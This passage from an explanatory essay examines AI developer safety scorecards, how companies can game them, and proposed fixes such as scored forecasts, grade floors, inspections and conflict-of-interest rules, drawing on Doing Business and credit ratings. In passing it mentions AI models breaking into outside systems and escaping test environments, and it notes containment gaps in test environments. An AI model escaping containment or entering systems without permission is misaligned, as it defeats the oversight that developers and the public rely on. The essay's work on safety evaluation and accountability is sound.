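| Developers | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nine in both editions | 55 | 49 |
| The five only in the 2024 edition | 63 | |
| The four only in the 2025 edition | | 22 |
| **All** | **58** | **41** |

The average for the nine developers in both editions fell by 6 points, compared with 17 for the full index. The researchers had revised the indicators in 2025 and added harder ones, which could account for some or all of those 6 points. But the new indicators can't easily explain why IBM rose from 64 to 95 while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some companies probably did become more secretive, but the 17-point fall greatly exaggerates how widespread this was.

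### Tests that stop being informative

A test is saturated when so many models do well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Several published tests of biological knowledge are saturated or close to it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, even though the experts answered questions from their own specialities.

Gaming is an unlikely explanation, because a high score on such a test suggests that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer that wanted to look safe would prefer a low score. The models became more capable. But a scorecard that gives credit for running tests, whether or not they are still informative, leaves room for gaming. A company could keep running an old, cheap test and get the same credit as a competitor that paid for laboratory trials with people. Anthropic has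 admitted that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which suggests that uninformative tests are a problem even for companies that test a lot.

### When companies talk better than they act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" in the industry. It said leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and it called such commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute campaigns for stricter laws, and its judgement concerns companies' public statements in general, not attempts to raise a grade. But a rater that gives credit for promises will overrate a company that makes them freely.

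The institute also tells each company how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort", much as the World Bank did in its memorandums. Some of its advice would be expensive or painful to follow. OpenAI, for example, would have to stop its leaders from overriding its own safety advisory group. Companies can follow other advice, at first, by publishing a document. For instance, the institute recommends that Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai publish a full safety framework. In the model above, a company that cared only about its grade would publish the document first.

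Meta climbed two places in July 2026, partly because of a longer safety framework. It is the closest AI parallel to the countries that climbed the *Doing Business* rankings. But there is no evidence that Meta wrote the framework to raise its grade rather than to comply with new laws, and no one has measured whether the risk from its models changed. No AI developer's response to a safety scorecard yet meets all three conditions for proven gaming.

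### What companies have done in response

Scorecards have visibly changed some of what companies do, mostly what they disclose. The best-measured example is the extra information that developers gave Stanford in 2024. In another example, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). This probably means that the number reached five for the first time, because OpenAI had already answered questions for the July edition. The survey covers matters that outsiders can't easily check, such as whistleblower protections, so the answers gave reviewers information beyond public documents.

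Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a company has become safer. But the answers create a written record that journalists, employees and courts can later compare with the facts.

A rating may be useful even if companies don't change in direct response to it. Ranking Digital Rights, an older scorecard, has rated technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how they treat their users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 edition that drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups. The study found that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to pressure companies.

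Almost no money depends on safety grades so far, so *s* in the model is close to zero and AI developers have had little reason to game the grades. That would change if an insurer set its prices by grade or a government refused to buy from any company graded below a C. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a company might not be able to hire enough of them to do both the extra paperwork and the actual safety work.

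## How to build a better AI safety scorecard

Governments and researchers have tried many ways to improve ratings. The United States removed credit ratings from some of its financial rules after 2010, the European Union regulates raters of credit and sustainability, and outside experts have reviewed *Doing Business* several times. Researchers have also proposed standards for grading and auditing AI developers. A scorecard maker can borrow from all of these, but every remedy has drawbacks, few have strong evidence behind them, and some conflict with each other.

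### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A scorecard should state which events, if any, its grades are supposed to predict. At present, no event can prove a C+ for safety practices wrong. A rater could name events such as a model breaking into an outside organisation's systems, someone stealing model weights, or a developer releasing a model without the tests its own safety framework requires. Each event needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it happened. A rater who only wants to describe practices should say so, to warn insurers not to treat the grades as forecasts.

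If only the developer can know that an event occurred, a secretive developer will look safe. Events that outsiders can detect, or that the law requires developers to report, are better choices because they reduce this problem.

The rater can then publish a probability of each event for each developer and check the forecasts afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

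The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores zero and a lower score is better. Suppose that a rater makes these forecasts for four developers, and only developer A has an incident:

| Developer | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.105** |

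A rater who gave all four developers a 20% chance would have scored 0.19. The first rater did better by telling the developers apart, although four forecasts are too few to rule out luck.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the rater publishes *q*, then:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The rater can't change the first part, and the second part is smallest when *q* equals *p*. So a rater who moves a forecast toward the consensus for fear of being wrong alone should expect a worse score.

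Scoring forecasts of catastrophes works badly because catastrophes are so rare. If the true yearly chance is 1%, a rater who says 2% can expect a score only 0.0001 worse than a rater who says 1%. Each would need to make about 1,600 independent forecasts before the expected gap between their scores was twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If the true chance is 20% and one rater says 20% while the other says 40%, 64 forecasts each are enough. A rater who forecast four less severe events for each of nine developers every six months would make 72 forecasts a year. In practice, the comparison would take more forecasts than this, because one contractor's mistake can cause several incidents, so the forecasts would not all be independent.

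A rater who forecasts break-ins well may still be bad at forecasting epidemics. The lesser events should therefore be plausible steps towards a catastrophe, such as a model escaping from its test environment. The rater can still publish an opinion about catastrophes, but should say that nobody has been able to test it.

### Separate grades and a floor

Outside reviewers told the World Bank in 2013 and again in 2021 to stop ranking countries by a total score. *Doing Business: External Panel Review* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021) repeated several reasons from earlier reviews, including that the weights were arbitrary and that many countries had such similar scores that a small change in regulation could move one of them many places. For 14% of the combinations of country and topic, the Bank had only one or two local experts.

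After the 2013 review, the Bank's management refused to drop the ranks, partly because it thought a report without them would get less attention. It also argued that someone else would calculate them anyway. Alfaro and colleagues replied that the Bank and its clients would probably take an outsider's ranking less seriously, which they thought would be an improvement.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also advises against a single grade. It proposes grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, including how credible the plan is, how well it would survive surprises, and whether the company can carry it out. A framework with Fs on the first two and As on the other five would average 2.9 out of 4, almost a B, even though there would be little reason to think it worked.

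The rubric concedes that readers may average the grades themselves. It suggests that a rater who wants a total could multiply the scores for three groups of criteria, so that a very low score in one group drags down the result:

| | Scores in the three groups | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven framework | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Even framework | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

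The suggested formula also gives each group a weight, but the weights would not change how the frameworks rank, because giving one group a weight of 2 doubles every framework's product. To make a group count for more, the rater would have to raise its score to a higher power.

A simpler rule would cap the overall grade at one letter above the worst domain grade. In the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, this would have changed only Meta's grade, from D+ to D. The cap would matter more for a company that was excellent in most domains and terrible in one. But it would let a grading mistake in one domain decide the overall grade, so a rater should apply it only to domains with good evidence.

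### Reviewers who grade alone first

Reviewers who discuss a company before grading it may all adopt the most confident reviewer's opinion. The rubric describes a Delphi study, which reduces this risk. Reviewers first grade each framework alone and give their reasons. They then see the group's combined grades and anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop, and may change their own grades.

The discussion can correct a reviewer who missed an important document. It can also lead reviewers to side with the best-known expert instead of the best argument, a risk acknowledged in the rubric. The rater should therefore publish both rounds of grades without the reviewers' names. Readers could then see whether a C came from agreement or from a split between Bs and Ds, and how much the grades changed after the discussion.

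The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) uses a different form of independence. According to the European Parliament, it requires a borrower that wants a rating for a complex financial product to hire at least two agencies, which rate the product separately. Neither method helps much if all the raters rely on the same flawed document. A panel could give some reviewers inspection results and others only public documents, and then compare their grades.

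### Comparable and current grades

Changes to a method make grades harder to compare over time, as Chile's fall in *Doing Business* showed. The World Bank revised the method nine times for its tax indicator alone. A rater should settle each method before collecting evidence, give it a version number, and rescore old editions when the method changes. Raters can republish old data, as the World Bank did when it issued corrected figures for the whole history of *Doing Business* after the scandal.

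If nobody collected the data needed to rescore past editions by a new method, the rater can score one new edition by both methods, which means grading every company twice. Suppose a company scored 2.3 last year and now scores 2.4 by the old method and 2.0 by the new one. Its practices improved slightly, and the change of method lowered its score by 0.4 points.

Grades also need updates between editions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions are no longer met. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get a thorough periodic review, and a new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra one.

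The European Union requires credit rating agencies to review their ratings of governments at least every six months. Each December, agencies must also publish a calendar of the next year's sovereign ratings, which makes it harder to choose a downgrade's date for its effect. An AI safety rater could publish a similar calendar, along with a short list of events that justify an earlier change.

Small, frequent changes should do less damage than one late, drastic downgrade. But a rater under pressure after an incident may overreact, as the credit agencies were accused of doing in Asia. To avoid this, it could mark the grade as under review, revise its forecasts immediately, and change the grade only after examining the company's practices.

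### Inspection

Alfaro and colleagues wanted *Doing Business* to ask a representative sample of companies what had happened to them, because the written law was a poor guide to their experience. The equivalent for AI developers is to inspect how they work. The 2026 break-ins show what an inspection might find. If 5% of a developer's test environments have an open route to the internet, a random check of 20 environments has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and a check of 60 has a 95% chance.

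Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only level 1. They recommend level 2 for the leading developers in the near term and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Many of these researchers work for organisations that carry out assessments, which might gain from this plan, but the weakness of document-based grades supports their argument.

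A reader also needs to know how much an inspector could see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose publishing six kinds of information with every evaluation:

- who did it
- what it covered
- how it worked
- what access and resources the evaluators had
- who chose and paid them
- who reviewed the result

One study scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, rating each item from 0 (missing) to 2 (thorough). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for evaluators' access and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure only how much the reports disclosed, so an evaluator could do excellent work and still score 0 on access for not describing it.

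A developer can punish inspectors for criticism by ending their access. Laws that guarantee access would be the strongest protection. Without them, a scorecard's publisher could separate the inspectors from the people who assign grades, and agree with the developer on a fixed period of access. If the developer ended access early, the publisher would report it and treat the affected practices as unverified, which would give the developer a reason to let the inspectors stay.

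### Questions the developer can't prepare for

A developer that knows every scorecard question in advance can improve its answers instead of reducing risk. In the earlier model of a safety team, rewriting policies earned three points a month and reducing risk earned one. At $50,000 a point, the team spent only two of its twelve months reducing risk.

Now suppose that the rater replaces half of the points for policies with unannounced questions about practice. A month of rewriting policies then earns 1.5 points, and the team's best choice becomes:

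(12 − r) + s = 1.5s, so r = 12 − 0.5s

At $50,000 a point (*s* = 5), the team now spends 9.5 months reducing risk. This assumes the rater can measure practice accurately, and nobody has tested the idea on AI developers.

Changing the questions every year would prevent the comparisons over time that fixed methods are meant to allow. A rater can keep a public core of indicators fixed, use only that core to show trends, and rotate the other indicators.

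If the questions are secret, people may also suspect that the rater chose them to hurt a particular company. The rater could announce the topics but not the questions, and give a sealed list of the questions to an outside reviewer before collecting evidence. After publication, everyone could see the list and check that it hadn't changed. Developers should have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, but not to negotiate their grades.

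### Money and affiliations

A rater should not grade work it helped produce. Alfaro and colleagues told the World Bank to stop selling advice on how to improve a *Doing Business* score, and to keep staff who lent to or advised governments away from the report. The same rule would have kept SaferAI from scoring the safety framework it had helped G42 write.

Ownership can matter as well as fees. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) cites a study which found that Moody's gave better ratings than its competitors did to companies in which its two largest shareholders had important investments. According to Parltrack, European rules limit a related conflict by barring anyone who owns at least 5% of one credit agency from owning 5% or more of another.

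The European Union extended this approach to sustainability (ESG) raters. According to Lexaris, the ESG law requires a rater to disclose its owners, its objective, the weights in its total score, and whether its method rests on scientific evidence. Two sets of more detailed rules followed in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) explains that one covers these disclosures and the other how raters separate their ratings from their other business.

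Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose all financial ties, with a required waiting period for anyone moving to or from a developer. The field is small, so strict rules could exclude many of the people who know most. A scorecard could instead let reviewers with a conflict grade every company except the one involved. If reviewers' errors are independent, losing one of seven grades for a company raises the typical error of its average by only 8%.

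A reviewer who sits out can still distort the result, because some reviewers are harsher than others. If six reviewers give a company 2.0 and the seventh would have given it 1.0, the seventh reviewer's absence raises the company's grade by 0.14 points. The rater can correct for this by comparing how each reviewer grades the other companies.

### Who checks the rater

Staff altered *Doing Business* data despite the team's internal review. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, found that nine of the 15 staff members interviewed had felt pressure to manipulate data and that eight had done so. Five of the nine known irregularities had passed all three layers of the team's checks.

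A simple record of late changes would have revealed more. The staff made 112 changes to three editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, and they were the same nine that staff later reported as irregular. A rater should therefore log every late change with a reason and the name of the person who approved it, in a log that an outsider could read in an afternoon.

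Alfaro and colleagues went further, recommending a permanent outside board that would recalculate the whole report before publication. They also wanted the Bank to publish its code and each expert's answers, without names. But outside reviewers need some power to get their advice followed. The Bank had rejected the 2013 advice to drop its rankings, and both the 2018 controversy and the later scandal were about rankings.

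The United States has a permanent but weak overseer for credit rating agencies. Congress created the Office of Credit Ratings in 2010, and it examines every recognised agency each year. Partnoy reports that the office found that one large agency had repeatedly used incorrect methods, and that staff at another had learned of errors in many models but hadn't analysed their effects. The office rarely names the agencies at fault and can't bring cases itself, so its findings seldom have consequences for them. When Partnoy requested the names under freedom of information law, the Securities and Exchange Commission refused.

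Stricter oversight can also backfire. Partnoy cites a study which found that after the 2010 reforms, agencies gave lower ratings, issued more false warnings, and made less informative downgrades. One explanation is that agencies became too cautious because they feared punishment, although Partnoy doubts that regulation was the cause.

The European Union gave its supervisor more power. Its ESG law (European Union, 2024) lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) refuse a rater permission to operate, and withdraw permission from one that lied to obtain it or seriously broke the rules. ESMA also keeps a public register of raters. It is too early to know whether ratings will improve, because the law has applied only since July 2, 2026. Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* gives November 2 as the deadline for existing raters to apply.

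Such rules are expensive for small organisations. ESMA dropped or clarified some requirements that seemed too burdensome when it prepared the detailed standards (*Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation*, 2025). A licensing system could have stopped a one-person project like AI Lab Watch from starting. AI scorecards could begin with a voluntary outside reviewer who has the right to publish criticism. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body with government-approved standards to supervise AI auditors. That would make more sense once governments or insurers rely on their work.

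### No automatic consequences

Governments and companies should avoid rules that automatically punish a developer for one bad grade. If a government refused to buy from any developer graded below a C, a developer just under the cutoff would lose a contract over a tiny difference in score. The rule would also encourage developers to game the scorecard.

Rules that rely on ratings are also hard to remove. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to take credit ratings out of their regulations. Seven years later, Partnoy found that federal laws on highway and water projects still required particular ratings, and that the Federal Communications Commission had written a new rule based on credit ratings in 2016. State laws and pension funds also still used them, and California's largest public pension fund had increased its reliance on the three big agencies.

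Partnoy considers bank regulation the best exception. Regulators explained to banks how to judge a bond without relying on its rating. A bank may still look at the rating, but it must consider other evidence, record its reasoning and make the final decision itself. A company buying AI could follow the same rule and treat a bad grade as a reason to ask the developer more questions.

Developers may ignore a grade that has no consequences, so a low grade could trigger an inspection. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the developers they buy from. This is safer than requiring a particular grade because the buyer still has to read the findings.

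### An example on one page

A scorecard that followed these rules might look like this for an invented developer, Larkfield AI. The ranges show the lowest and highest grades that seven reviewers gave before they talked to one another.

**Larkfield AI, January 2027 (method 2.1)**

| Domain | Grade | Range | Best evidence | Last edition, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | B | B- to B+ | Inspectors repeated two tests | B- |
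| Containment during tests | D | D- to C- | Inspectors found 2 of 20 test environments open to the internet | Not inspected |
| Security of model weights | C | D to B | Larkfield's own answers | C |
| Protection against misuse | B- | C+ to B | Outsiders tested the safeguards | C+ |
| Governance | B | B- to B+ | Documents and staff interviews | B+ |
| **Overall** | **C** | | Average of C+, lowered by the floor | |

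| Forecast | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| By December 31, 2027, a Larkfield model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, and Larkfield, the organisation or a government publicly confirms it | 15% | 5–30% |
| By December 31, 2027, Larkfield releases a model without publishing the test results that its safety framework requires | 10% | 4–20% |

| Notes | |
|---|---|
| Dates | Evidence ends on December 31, 2026. The grades expire on July 15, 2027, or earlier after a major new model, a change to the safety framework or a serious incident. |
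| Conflicts of interest | Two foundations pay for the scorecard. No AI developer contributes, and the rater has never advised Larkfield. One member of the panel worked there until 2025 and did not grade it. Larkfield read a draft, and the rater corrected two factual errors. |
| Use | No contract or rule should depend on the overall grade alone. |

A customer can see from the scorecard that containment is the first thing to ask about. The inspectors found a problem in 2 of the 20 environments they checked (10%), but with so few checks the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Security has the widest range because the reviewers could rely only on what the company told them.

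If neither forecast event happens, the rater's Brier score for Larkfield will be 0.016. If only the break-in happens, it will be 0.366. Readers could not learn much about the rater from either score until they could combine it with dozens of others.

### How existing scorecards compare

The table checks three safety scorecards against the rules, including the inactive AI Lab Watch.

| Rule | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's study of frameworks | AI Lab Watch |
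|---|---|---|---|
| Names the events it predicts | No | No | No |
| Publishes and scores forecasts | No | No | No |
| Shows domains separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets a floor | No | No | No |
| Shows how far reviewers disagreed | No, individual grades are confidential | Partly, it gives reasons for every score | No, one person did the scoring |
| Keeps its method comparable | No, it added two indicators | Partly, SaferAI says its method is fixed | No, its author rewrote it |
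| Updates grades between editions | No | No, it was a single study | No longer |
| Verifies practices by inspection | No, though it uses outside tests | No | No |
| Includes unannounced indicators | No | No | No |
| Discloses conflicts of interest | Partly, it names its reviewers | Partly, it disclosed its help to G42 | Partly, it said it had no funding |
| Lets outsiders check the result | No | Yes | Yes |
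| Has no automatic consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the study of the White House commitments mainly measure what companies disclose, so inspection matters less for them. Neither forecasts incidents, and in both, a company can make up for a zero on one topic with points on another.

The Future of Life Institute could fix some of these faults in its next edition without more access or much more money. Its seven reviewers already write down reasons for their grades, so it could publish each reviewer's grades without naming the reviewers. If it also asked each reviewer for two probabilities per company, it could average the answers into 18 forecasts and score them a year later.
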